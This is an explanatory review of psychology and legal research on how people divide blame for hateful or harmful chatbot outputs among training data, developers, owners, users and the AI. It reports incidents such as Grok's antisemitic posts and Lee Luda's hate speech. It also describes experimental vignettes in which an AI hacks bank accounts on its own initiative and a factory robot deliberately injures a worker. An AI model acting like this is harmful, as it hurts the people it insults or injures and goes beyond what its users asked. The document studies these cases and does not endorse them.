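# How people assign blame for harmful chatbot outputs among data, developers and owners

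## The parties behind a chatbot and how people judge blame

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system that learns which words tend to follow others from a very large body of text. These chatbots sometimes produce hateful text, meaning slurs, insults or false accusations aimed at people for their ethnicity, religion, sex or a similar trait. Several parties could have affected such an output. Someone gathered the training data, the text the model learned from. A developer trained and adjusted the model, an owner runs the chatbot for the public and profits from it, and a user typed the message it answered. Psychologists, computer scientists and legal scholars have studied how people divide blame among these parties, but mostly with short invented cases and mostly for harms other than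 hateful speech.

### One reply, traced back to its sources

Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot why a parcel is late. The chatbot answers that drivers from a certain ethnic group steal parcels, and uses a slur for them. People made decisions at seven or more points leading up to that reply.

| Stage | What happens | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The shopper types a question. Another user might type bait, such as a request to imitate a bigot. | The user |
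| Release | Someone judges the chatbot ready for the public, after more or less testing. | The owner for the chatbot, the developer for the model |
| Output filter | A second program checks each draft reply and blocks some of them. | The owner, often with a filter that the developer supplies |
| System prompt | Standing written instructions reach the model before any user message. | The owner; the developer may add rules of its own |
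| Fine-tuning | Further training adjusts the model's behaviour, commonly with sample answers that people have written or rated. | The developer, sometimes the owner too |
| Main training | The model learns to predict the next word across the whole body of text. | The developer |
| Data collection | Staff choose which websites, books and forums to copy and which pages to throw out. | The developer, or an outside group whose collection the developer adopts |

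The slur probably came from the bottom row of the table, in sentences that strangers wrote on websites years earlier without parcels or chatbots in mind. At each later stage, somebody let the pattern through, weakened it or strengthened it.

In the parcel case the developer and the owner are two firms, because the retailer rents its model. The retailer can rewrite the system prompt in minutes, but it can't redo the main training and may know little about the data. The developer knows the model far better but may never see the retailer's prompt. If the retailer has instead downloaded a model whose files are free to copy, the developer can't correct that copy. Elsewhere one firm is both developer and owner. OpenAI trains and runs ChatGPT, and xAI trained Grok and ran it on the social network X, where it posted antisemitic messages in July 2025. Studies of blame don't always distinguish the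 developer from the owner. In some, participants judge a "programmer", which suggests an individual, and in others a "company", which could mean either firm.

### Four questions under one word

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates them using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility concerns who or what brought the harm about. Porter and colleagues suggest counting as a cause any necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. This test is broad enough to include the hateful web pages, the missing filter and the shopper's innocent question. Moral responsibility concerns fault and is the sense closest to blame. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, so it determines who should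 have prevented the reply and who should prevent the next one. Legal liability determines who must pay for or repair the harm.

Who is at fault, who should pay and who can prevent further harm may have different answers in the same case. If the developer knew that its model tended to produce slurs in conversations about complaints and told nobody, the developer is at fault. The retailer may still owe the shopper compensation, and it can also prevent more slurs immediately by switching on a filter. The law has long separated these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, and plenty of people cause harm without doing anything unlawful. Some theorists, including the legal scholar Richard Posner, would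 place liability on whoever could have avoided the loss at the lowest cost, which bases payment on the ability to prevent harm rather than on fault.

The parties differ in the kinds of responsibility they can bear. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but can't bear moral or legal responsibility. They rule out moral responsibility because such a system can't choose to act otherwise, and legal responsibility because no legal system treats it as a person. Companies can bear both. Training data can only be a cause of harm, so a complaint about the data is incomplete unless it includes who selected them.

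Questions about blame also differ in whether they concern the past or the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* contrasts judgments about who was at fault for an accident with judgments about the duties a person has from now on. Participants in experiments may switch between the two. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) deliberately didn't define blame for their participants, because they would then have been measuring how well people could follow the definition. That choice is sensible, but it means a high blame rating for a developer could reflect anger about the past, a wish that developers would test more, or a view about who can afford to pay.

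### Which causes stand out

Seven decisions led to the parcel reply, but few people would name all seven as causes. Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré studied the ordinary use of the word "cause" to try to state the rules by which people select one or two. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, checked those rules against several decades of later experiments and found support for the main two.

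Under the first rule, people pick out whatever is abnormal as the cause. They usually say that a short circuit caused a house fire, not oxygen, although the fire could not have started without oxygen. What counts as normal depends on the setting, so if a fire broke out in a laboratory that takes care to exclude oxygen, people might well name oxygen as the cause.

The second rule favours free and deliberate human acts. In one example, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, and just as the flames are dying a second person pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré held that the second person's act becomes the cause of the forest fire, whereas a light breeze that revived the flames would not. When psychologists tested versions of this story, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind.

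Hart and Honoré focused mainly on how people single out unusual events as causes, but Summers adds that experiments show people also single out forbidden actions. In one experiment, administrative assistants may take pens from a receptionist's desk and professors may not, though both regularly do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist runs out. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. People also treat a failure to act as a cause when there was a norm to act. Most of what a developer or owner might have done wrong is a failure to act, such as leaving hateful pages in the data or skipping a test, so whether people see it as a cause depends on what they think such firms ought to do.

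British judges often say they settle questions of legal causation by common sense, so lay judgments may carry some weight in court. Critics reply that the phrase "common sense" hides policy choices.

### Control and the pull of dislike

People need more than a cause to assign blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) write that observers "blame people, not physics", so they blame nobody for a broken window until they have decided that some agent broke it.

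On one influential account, the agent must then have control. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, describes three links between a person's mind, act and consequences, and argues that observers judge each as a matter of degree.

- *Volitional behaviour control* links mind to act. It is high when someone acted freely, on purpose and with an understanding of what the act meant. Threats, incapacity and ignorance lower it.
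- *Causal control* links act to consequence. It is high when the act was enough to produce the harm and few other causes contributed, and low when the harm would have happened anyway.
- *Volitional outcome control* links mind to consequence. It is high when the person wanted the harm and foresaw it. Observers may also hold someone to this standard who did neither, if they think any reasonable person would have seen the harm coming. Negligence earns blame by this route.

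Alicke discusses an experiment that shows the effect of causal control. An employer takes an employee to dinner and orders her a dish containing wine, and she dies of an allergic reaction to the wine. The other dish he considered also contained wine in one version of the story but not in the other. Participants treated his choice as more of a cause when the other dish would have saved her. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is whether a different prompt or a working filter would have kept the slur from appearing.

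People also consider how someone came to lack control, which Alicke calls process control. A man who locks himself out while an appliance is running can't put out the fire it starts, but he is responsible for being locked out. Alicke uses the same idea to explain why observers blame parents for a destructive child. It also fits AI developers rather well. A developer may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted a particular reply, but an observer can answer that the developer chose to release an unpredictable system. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which autonomous machines do harm and no human can fairly be blamed. If Alicke is right, ordinary observers will often think a human is to blame in such cases.

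So far this is close to what a moral philosopher would recommend. Alicke's more troubling claim is that the urge to blame can also distort how people judge the evidence. People react at once to a harm and to those involved, and may then exaggerate the control of someone they dislike, demand less proof, or look for facts that support their verdict. In one of his studies, participants read about a homeowner who drank two beers and later shot a presumed intruder. They gave the beers and his bad mood a larger causal role when the victim turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than when the victim was a violent burglar, though he had drunk the same amount in both stories. Their causal ratings didn't account for how much they blamed him, which suggests that they blamed him first and judged the causes afterwards. Alicke concedes that few experiments had shown such direct effects when he wrote.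 The possibility is still a problem for research on hateful chatbots, because the output disgusts people and the firms behind it are often famous and sometimes unpopular. People may rate a company's control as high partly because of what they think of the company.

### Nine factors, and whether the machine has a mind

*Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) sets out a longer checklist of nine factors, which researchers at University College London and their collaborators drew up with AI in mind. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) defines most of these factors in its scheme for sorting participants' explanations.

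| Factor | Meaning | In the parcel case |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The party helped bring the harm about | True of every party, and of the data |
| Role | The party's position and the duties that go with it | The retailer serves customers; the developer supplies the model |
| Knowledge | What the party itself could foresee | What the developer's own tests had shown |
| Objective foreseeability | How likely the harm was, whatever anyone expected | How often the model really produces slurs |
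| Capability | The party's skills and competence | The developer can retrain the model; the shopper can't |
| Intent | A commitment to perform the act | A user sets out to make the chatbot say something vile |
| Desire | A wish for the outcome, with or without a plan | A user hopes for a slur to share with friends |
| Autonomy | The party decides free of another's control | A retailer stuck with the developer's settings has less |
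| Character | The party's moral character | A firm has a name for carelessness |

Alicke's three links cover most of the checklist. Role and character are the clearest additions, and in his model character affects blame mainly through the quick reaction that distorts the other judgments. Because the checklist doesn't weight its factors, it can show whether a fact should raise or lower blame, but not whether a developer's knowledge outweighs a user's intent. Answering that requires experiments.

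Several factors in blame apply only to something with a mind, so the machine's share of blame depends on mind perception, which is how far people see it as able to think, plan or feel. Psychologists commonly split this into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. A person can see a chatbot as having plenty of agency but no experience. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier work in which participants who saw more mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the humans less accountable.

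Carro and Lagnado compared blame for people and machines directly. In a story about the hacking of bank accounts, one party ordered the theft and the other carried it out. Average blame for carrying it out was 47 out of 100 when an AI system obeyed a human, and 87 when a human obeyed an AI system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the machine as less free to refuse. This is a natural interpretation, but the researchers didn't measure perceived control.

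In three studies with 1,153 participants, Lima and colleagues asked people to judge an AI system, its designer and its user. The fairness and harmfulness of a decision had little or no effect on how much participants blamed the system. Their blame depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who thought it did blamed the system about as much as the humans, and those who thought it didn't did not blame the system. An average blame score for a chatbot may therefore mix two groups and not represent the views of either.

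### What these accounts predict

It is fairly safe to expect that people will seldom blame training data, and that when they do, they will go on to blame whoever chose the data. Data are a cause, often a necessary one, but they have no duties to neglect, and no knowledge or desires. Hateful pages are also so common on the open web that they are a normal background condition, like the oxygen in the house fire. The prediction is weaker when the data are unusual for their purpose, as oxygen is in the sealed laboratory. For example, people might be more likely to blame the data if a shopping assistant had learned its English from an extremist forum.

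A rough check comes from Franklin and colleagues, who coded 1,342 tweets about incidents that included a fatal crash of a self-driving Uber, a biased hiring tool at Amazon and an algorithm that predicted students' A-level grades. Of these tweets, 563 held some party responsible. Six of them, about 1%, blamed the data, while 180 blamed the algorithm. The share for data is somewhat too low for the present purpose, because the sample also included road accidents and admissions scandals that involved no AI and so had no training data to blame. None of the incidents they list involved a hateful outburst by a chatbot.

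How much blame a user attracts depends on the message they send. The shopper with the late parcel did something ordinary and permitted, and should attract almost no blame. Someone who spends an hour coaxing the same chatbot into a slur resembles the person with the petrol, because they act freely and deliberately to bring about that outcome after everyone else has finished their work. Both of Hart and Honoré's rules then identify the user as the cause.

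It is harder to predict how much people will blame developers. Developers are only indirectly involved in the reply, and hardly any of them want it, but they know the most about the model, are the most able to change it, and chose to release it. The theories suggest substantial blame, of the kind that goes with negligence, and more if the developer had a warning. Carro and Lagnado tested a similar case in one version of their bank story, where a malicious user orders the theft. The developer had discovered in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer higher than the user for foreseeing the harm (81 against 71 out of 100). They still blamed the user more (88 against 78), so intent counted for more than foresight, though by less than one might have guessed.

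The owner falls between the two, and theory covers it least. A retailer that wrote an ordinary system prompt and relied on the developer's assurances has a role and some capability but little knowledge. One that instructed its chatbot to be "edgy" has acted deliberately late in the chain, and should draw blame away from the developer much as the petrol draws it from the cigarette. Profit is not one of the nine factors, so if people blame owners for making money from a chatbot, it must be because they think profit brings duties or because it makes them like the firm less. When one firm is both developer and owner, all of these considerations apply to it.

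Under Alicke's model, people would blame the machine very little if they think it has no mind, and a lot if they think it plans. The tweets about algorithms suggest that many people do blame machines, or at least talk as if they do.

### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short case and rate the parties involved. Researchers write several versions of the case that differ in one or two details and randomly assign each participant to read one. If the groups give different ratings, the changed detail is the most likely reason.

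Carro and Lagnado's first study used a simple design in which all participants read the same story. Fifty people from the UK and the US read that a user, Henry Brown, had asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and that the system had decided by itself to hack accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. Participants could rate only Brown and the system. They rated how much each caused the loss, was to blame for it and foresaw it, and how likely the loss would have been without each of them. Each rating used a separate scale from 0 to 100. The average blame rating was 78 for the system and 45 for Brown.

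Brown's average rating was 45, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) of 35 points, so some participants must have found him nearly blameless and others largely at fault. The 45 does not mean that people thought Brown 45% to blame, because separate ratings need not add up to 100, and with more parties they usually exceed it. In a later study, the researchers added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Average blame was then 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI system and 36 for Brown, or 187 in total. Rescaled to shares, that would be about 44%, 37% and 19%, but the same people might not have chosen those shares if asked.

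Other researchers make participants divide 100% of the blame among the parties, much as a court apportions damages. But each party added to the list then takes points from the others by arithmetic alone, so a programmer may look less blameworthy merely because a company is also listed. When each party is rated on a separate scale, a drop in blame needs a psychological explanation. Carro and Lagnado believe they found such a drop. Brown's blame averaged 50 when the story left out the developer and 36 when it included the developer, even though the second version added that Brown had left the system unsupervised. Blame for the AI system fell only from 74 to 68. They conclude that adding a human to the chain reduces the blame on other humans but leaves the machine's score largely unchanged. The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is thin. Brown's drop was barely statistically significant,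 and the test of whether his blame fell by more than the machine's found no reliable difference.

An effect size expresses a difference relative to how much the data vary, so that readers can compare studies that used different scales. The most common, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the same people rate both parties, researchers often divide instead by the standard deviation of the gaps between each person's two ratings and call the result *d*<sub>z</sub>. In the first bank study, the average gap in blame was 33 points and *d*<sub>z</sub> was 0.66, which implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 50 points. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly three participants in four blamed the machine more than Brown, and one in four did the opposite. The standard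 deviation would have been about 42 if the two ratings were unrelated. Because it was larger, people who blamed the machine more must have tended to blame Brown less, although the task did not force them to lower one rating when they raised the other.

Some experiments report partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings associated with one factor after setting the others aside. Carro and Lagnado varied whether the human or the machine chose the goal and the means. The value for blame was 0.285, so over a quarter of the remaining variation came from how the story shifted blame between the human and the machine.

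Carro and Lagnado did not include the training data or a separate owner among the parties people could blame, so their averages can't show how much blame either would have drawn, or from which other parties. Franklin and colleagues turned to Twitter partly because researchers can only model the factors they measure, and people writing there unprompted also blamed the government, the media and "the system". The type of harm also matters. A hacked bank account is a clear crime involving a sum of money, whereas a slur offends people before they have worked out who did what. On Alicke's account, that is when dislike can most influence their judgment of blame.

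## Experiments that divide blame among programmer, company and machine

In a simple experiment on the parcel case, researchers would show people the slur, explain who chose the training data, who trained the model and who ran the chatbot, and ask how much each was to blame. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in English or Korean. The nearest studies concern other harms, such as a racist photo label, a factory robot that injures a worker and a counselling chatbot that fails a patient. Participants in most of these studies put a good deal of blame on the people behind the machine. Results differ more on how much blame the machine receives and whether programmers receive more than companies. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the cases, and a lot from how the researchers asked about blame.

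### The untested case

Korean research is worth checking because of Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female college student. The Seoul startup Scatter Lab modelled its speech on some 100 billion messages between couples on the app KakaoTalk and launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The Korea Times (2021) reported that it attracted more than 750,000 people in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. It then began to produce hate speech about minorities, disabled people, pregnant women and LGBTQ people.

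Luda would suit an experiment on blaming data. People tend to single out abnormal causes, and it is abnormal to train a public chatbot on couples' private messages. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* lists the use of those messages among the reasons for the public outcry and regulatory attention. However, Scatter Lab both developed and owned Luda, so even a good experiment could only have compared how much people blame the data and the firm.

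Published research on Luda seems to consist of case studies like Oh's. The closest Korean experiments are in 최 and 장's *AI의 의사결정에 대한 도덕판단에서 의인화가 미치는 영향* (2022; roughly, "The effect of anthropomorphism on moral judgments of AI decisions"). They test whether people hold an AI more responsible for decisions in hiring, medicine and law when it seems human.

A few other experiments involve racist machines but include few parties to blame. In *Racism, responsibility and autonomy in HCI* (2019), 334 people read about a crime predictor that unjustly rated a black defendant as more likely to reoffend than a white one. Participants thought an AI predictor had less autonomy than a human one, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how responsible participants held the two. These results don't cover the responsibility of whoever built the predictor or the authority that used it.

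The doctoral researcher Cui tested a case closer to hateful speech in *Blame the Bot*. In Cui's stories, either a man or an AI makes a biased hiring decision, with explicit racial slurs in one version and a neutral-sounding excuse in the other. The 224 participants, half of them White, rated how much they blamed the perpetrator, the AI's trainer and society. They blamed the human more than the AI, especially when there were slurs, and they blamed the trainer more when the bias came from the AI. Cui gives significance levels without averages, so the size of these differences is unclear. The trainer result may also be nearly true by definition, since a human recruiter has no AI trainer. The evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that people who excuse a machine look for a person behind it to blame.

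### How much blame the machine gets

The best-known experiments on dividing blame are in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024). In its first study, 180 people recruited online each read three of five cases based on real events. In one, an image-search assistant in Google Photos tagged a man's African American friends as gorillas. In the others, an AI showed violent videos to minors, displayed discriminatory attitudes towards disabled people, put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or censored important news. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties.

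| Party | Average share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 40.5% | 16.4 |
| Company | 34.8% | 14.3 |
| Government | 16.9% | 14.0 |
| AI | 7.8% | 10.2 |

The standard deviation of the AI's share is larger than its average, which suggests that many people gave the AI almost no responsibility and a minority gave it a good deal. Perceived mind accounted for part of this variation. On average, participants rated the AIs 2.5 out of 7 for agency and 1.6 for experience. Each extra point of perceived mind went with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company, while the programmer's share did not reliably change. This correlation doesn't establish that perceiving a mind in the AI makes people blame it.

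These averages combine all five cases, so they don't show how people divided responsibility for the racist label alone. Joo also collected the data in January and February 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few participants are likely to have had a long conversation with a chatbot.

An older experiment seems to point the other way. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven events from the news, including an AI beauty-contest judge that picked mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the event ended in a violation and whether participants learned about the AI's algorithm. When there was a violation, participants judged the AI's conduct as more wrong, but not that of the organisation, the programmer or the users.

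The result concerns the change in wrongness ratings between versions, not their level in either, so it doesn't show that people blamed the AI more than the humans. For example, people might rate an organisation 4 out of 7 whether or not the beauty judge turns out to be racist, perhaps because they dislike the idea of an automated beauty judge. If the AI's rating rises from 1 to 2, only the AI's rating has risen, but people still think worse of the organisation. So Joo's shares and these results could both be right about the same people.

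A hateful bot was very probably among the seven events. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022), which Shank co-wrote later, cites the 2018 study as a source on Twitter bots that used racist slurs. If one was included, the 2018 study is the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, since participants could judge the organisation, the programmer and the users. But the published summary gives only one result for all seven events, and participants were not asked about training data or a separate owner.

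Only 43.5% of the participants who read about a violation were sure that a moral violation had occurred, and the rest had less reason to blame anybody. Maninger and Shank found a similar pattern with 18 machine offences matched to human ones, such as a weight-loss kiosk or its human attendant commenting on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. People more often judged the machine's act to be not wrong, and they blamed machines less than humans. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) reports the same result for incidents that people had experienced themselves. In their explanations, participants often said that the AI was programmed and so had not meant it. A slur is a plainer offence than a skewed beauty contest, so a larger share of people would probably see a violation in the parcel case, though this is a guess.

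People blame a machine much more when they read that it had a motive. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran three experiments about George, a factory robot, and Lucy, who works beside it at a car-parts maker. In the second, 186 Americans read that George had cut Lucy's hand. In one version it had malfunctioned, and in the other it had learned that it worked faster without her and cut her on purpose. Participants rated how much they blamed the robot, the company and the developer team, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they would punish each, from 0 to 100.

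| Party | Blame, accident | Blame, on purpose | Punishment, accident | Punishment, on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer team | 4.86 | 5.39 | 58 | 72 |
| Company | 4.32 | 4.80 | 50 | 60 |
| Robot | 2.00 | 4.30 | 11 | 49 |

People blamed the robot 2.3 points more when it acted on purpose, and they also blamed the humans about half a point more. In the first experiment, where the robot killed Lucy, its motive made no reliable difference to how much people blamed the company or the developers. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suspect that the death was serious enough for people to blame the humans heavily either way. A hateful chatbot doesn't clearly match either the intentional or the accidental version, because few people would say it planned the slur, but the slur reads as though somebody meant it.

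The study whose machine is most like the one in the parcel case is about counselling. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, told 298 people about a patient who harms herself a few hours after talking to a therapist. The therapist is BeBetter, a virtual assistant, in half the versions and Ben, a helpline worker, in the other half. The versions also differ in whether the therapist is caring, follows a script or is uncaring. Participants rated each of three parties from 0 to 100: the therapist, the founder who had designed the assistant or trained the helpline worker, and the clinician who had recommended the service.

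When Ben, the human therapist, was uncaring, people blamed him far more than the founder who had trained him. In the chatbot version, Qiao and colleagues found no reliable difference in blame between BeBetter, its founder and the clinician at any of the three levels of empathy. Overall, people blamed the three parties more when the therapist was an AI. The researchers suggest that people see a closer causal link between a developer and an AI than between a trainer and an employee. This makes sense, since an employee can ignore his training, while a chatbot has little to act on besides its training.

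Finding "no reliable difference" does not show that blame was equal. The researchers compared many pairs of averages at once and corrected for the risk of false alarms, so only large gaps could count as reliable. The usual measure is the *t*-value, the gap divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the gap is). A value of about 2 is enough in a single comparison, but in this study a value of 3.6 only just met the threshold. The study could easily have missed a moderate tendency to blame the founder more than the chatbot. An average can also hide disagreement among participants. One wrote that BeBetter was a computer program and could carry no culpability at all, while another thought the assistant should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language.

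A newer experiment makes it unlikely that the machine's share of blame is trending upward, even though these results run from 8% in early 2022 to a tie with its developer in 2025. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, each in two of four cases of accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Like Joo's participants, they divided a fixed 100%, this time among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. Only 36% gave the AI any fault in either case. Four years on, and after the arrival of mass-market chatbots, people were still unwilling to give the machine a large part of a fixed total.

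How much blame people give the AI still depends heavily on the case. In the bank story that Carro and Lagnado used, the AI's rescaled share was 37%, almost five times its share in Joo's study. In the mock-juror study, people gave the AI some fault in about 40% of judgments on the leaked manuscript but only about 10% of those on the weight-loss plan.

Nguyen and colleagues also found weaker correlations than Joo between fault assigned to the AI and its perceived agency (0.12, compared with 0.36) and experience (0.11, compared with 0.39). One possible reason is that Joo asked about the AI in the story, whereas the mock jurors in Nguyen's study rated the AI systems they used in daily life.

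### Programmers and two kinds of company

Joo's participants assigned programmers about 6 percentage points more blame than companies, and Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants assigned developers about half a point more than companies on a seven-point scale. The company is a different party in the two studies, so the similar results don't amount to a replication.

| Study | Parties people could judge | What stands for the firm |
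|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 1 | AI, programmer, company, government | A company whose role varies by case; in the photo case Google is both developer and owner |
| Shank and DeSanti | AI, organisation, programmer, users | An organisation |
| Sullivan and Fosso Wamba | Robot, company, developer team | The car-parts maker that uses the robot |
| Qiao and colleagues | Chatbot, founder, clinician | The founder of the firm that develops the chatbot |
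| Nguyen and colleagues | AI, deployer, user, victim | A deployer, which also stands for the developer |

In Google's case, the programmer and the company are both on the developer's side. Some participants may have thought of an engineer who should have tested the labels on darker skin, and others of an employer that should have paid for the tests. Since both belong to one firm, adding their shares is safer. The developer's side then received about 75% of the responsibility, and the 6-point gap between the two shares mainly concerns whether people pictured a person or an institution. In the photo case, that 75% also includes any blame Google received as owner.

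The car-parts maker counts as an owner here because it runs the robot and profits from it, while the developer team is a separate party. Of the studies in the table, only this one comes close to comparing a developer with an owner, and participants blamed the developer more in all three experiments. Sullivan and Fosso Wamba suggest that people see developers as closer to the product and so better able to prevent the harm.

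That reasoning should carry over to a retailer that rents a language model, but the size of the gap may differ. Participants never learned who had built George, and some may have imagined a team inside the factory. The car-parts maker was also Lucy's employer, with a clear duty to keep her safe. A retailer's duty to the drivers its chatbot insults is less obvious, which might lower its blame. But the retailer wrote the system prompt and could have switched on a filter, which might raise its blame. In the third George experiment, the company was itself the victim, having lost orders and about a fifth of its quarterly profit. Unsurprisingly, people there blamed the developers more than the company, so the result adds little evidence about owners in general.

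Sullivan and Fosso Wamba left users out because they regarded the end user as the victim. Nguyen and colleagues merged the developer and the deployer because two firms can settle by contract how to share a loss, so a jury in an injury case need not do it for them. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes the comparison between developer and deployer. That comparison matters most for chatbots that run on a model rented from another firm, because a contract can settle which firm pays without settling who people think did wrong.

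### One opinion, two rankings

The answer format can change which party receives the most blame, even when the case and the parties stay the same. Suppose an invented participant, Dana, judges the parcel case. She thinks the developer was badly at fault for ignoring its own tests, the retailer was two-thirds as much at fault for running no filter, and the chatbot was not at fault. She regards the programmers' failure and their employer's failure as the same failure.

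| Party | Separate ratings, 0–100 | Shares of 100% | Shares with programmers off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 90 | 30% | not listed |
| Developer company | 90 | 30% | 60% |
| Retailer | 60 | 40% | 40% |
| Chatbot | 0 | 0% | 0% |

On separate scales, Dana can give the programmers and their company 90 each. When she has to divide a fixed 100%, she gives the retailer 40 and the developer's side 60, which she must split into 30 for the programmers and 30 for their company because the form lists them separately. The retailer moves from third place to first even though Dana hasn't changed her mind, and the developer company is first again if the researchers take the programmers off the list.

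Averaging can also reverse a ranking, even when no two parties overlap. Of two more hypothetical participants, a severe one rates the developer 60, the retailer 100 and the chatbot 80, while a lenient one rates them 40, 10 and 0. The retailer has the higher average, with 55 against 50 for the developer. If each person's ratings are converted into shares of 100%, the severe participant gives the developer 25% and the retailer 42%, and the lenient one gives them 80% and 20%. The developer then leads, with an average of 52.5% against 31%. The order changes because severe people move the average of separate ratings more, whereas a fixed total gives everyone the same amount of blame to hand out.

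Joo's second study used separate blame ratings from 1 to 7 for each party. When the AI had no human traits, programmers and the company received nearly equal ratings, at 5.8 and 5.6. Joo thinks the change of format probably influenced the answers and advises caution for that reason. The cases also changed, so the difference between the studies can't be attributed to the format alone.

In the bank experiments, Carro and Lagnado found no reliable difference in blame for the developer when the user was malicious (a rating of 78) and when the user was careless (82). But the developer's share of the total blame rose from 36% to 44%, almost entirely because people blamed the careless user so much less. A newspaper could report the same data as "developers blamed more when users are innocent" or as "users' conduct makes no difference to developers".

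The fixed total also complicates Joo's result on mind perception. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it more responsibility and gave the company less. Giving the AI more points required giving another party fewer, so the informative finding is that the points came mainly from the company and not from the programmer.

### Adding and removing names

The most direct evidence on how the list of parties affects blame comes from mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues. The jurors first divided fault among the AI, the victim, the deployer and the user. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three. In 97 of the 389 judgments that passed the researchers' checks, the juror had given the AI some fault and now had to reassign it.

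Three jurors first gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but each then did something different.

| Juror's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Scales everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Shifts fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

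In the second row, the AI's 15% is divided among the other parties in proportion to their original shares, so the deployer's 40% becomes 40 ÷ 0.85, or about 47%. In the third row, the deployer's share is lower than the 40% it had when the AI was on the list.

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that passes from the AI to the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) when measured against the first row, where the deployer takes all of the AI's blame, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when measured against proportional scaling. The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does, which the researchers discuss but don't fully endorse. Even the lower figure counts against the assumption that people who blame a chatbot are really blaming the firm behind it, because in a sizeable minority of judgments part of the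 machine's blame went to the person it had harmed or the person using it.

Adding a party to the list can matter as much as removing one. In a third study, Joo again had participants divide a fixed 100% of the blame, this time with an "AI management team" among the options. The team received about 30%, more than any other party, while the programmer received roughly a quarter. The study used a single case about violent videos, in which the team helped make the final decision on what was safe for children, so its large share partly reflects its role in the story. Participants in the first study could not blame such a team because it was not an option.

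Researchers who let people answer in their own words must still decide how to group the answers. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants judged chatbots that used manipulative tricks such as false authority or heavy flattery. In the false-authority case, 22 people held the company or developers responsible, 8 the language model and 2 the user. The researchers counted companies and developers as one group, so we can't tell how many of the 22 blamed each. In the flattery case, more people (6) held the user responsible.

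None of the experiments that divide blame lists training data as something participants can blame. The closest study is *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), in which a chatbot apologised for several kinds of error. Its apology for a biased answer attributed the bias to biased training data. Many participants drew their own distinctions between the code, the programmer and the company. The researchers wondered how people would have reacted if the apology had named one of those instead, which would be inexpensive to test.

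When participants divide a fixed amount of blame, adding "the training data" to the list could distort their answers. A participant who meant "they trained it on garbage" would probably lower the developer's score by assigning blame to the data. It would be better to list the people who chose the data and ask separately how much the data caused the output. Researchers should also say whether those people worked for the developer, because otherwise one firm's fault could again end up in two rows, as with the programmers and their employer in Dana's answers.

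## Experiments that change how the chatbot is described

A firm can shape how people picture its chatbot by giving it a name and a personality, writing about it as though it made its own decisions, or attributing a hateful reply to the training data. If any of this shifted blame from the people who build and run the chatbot to the chatbot itself, firms would have an easy way to escape criticism.

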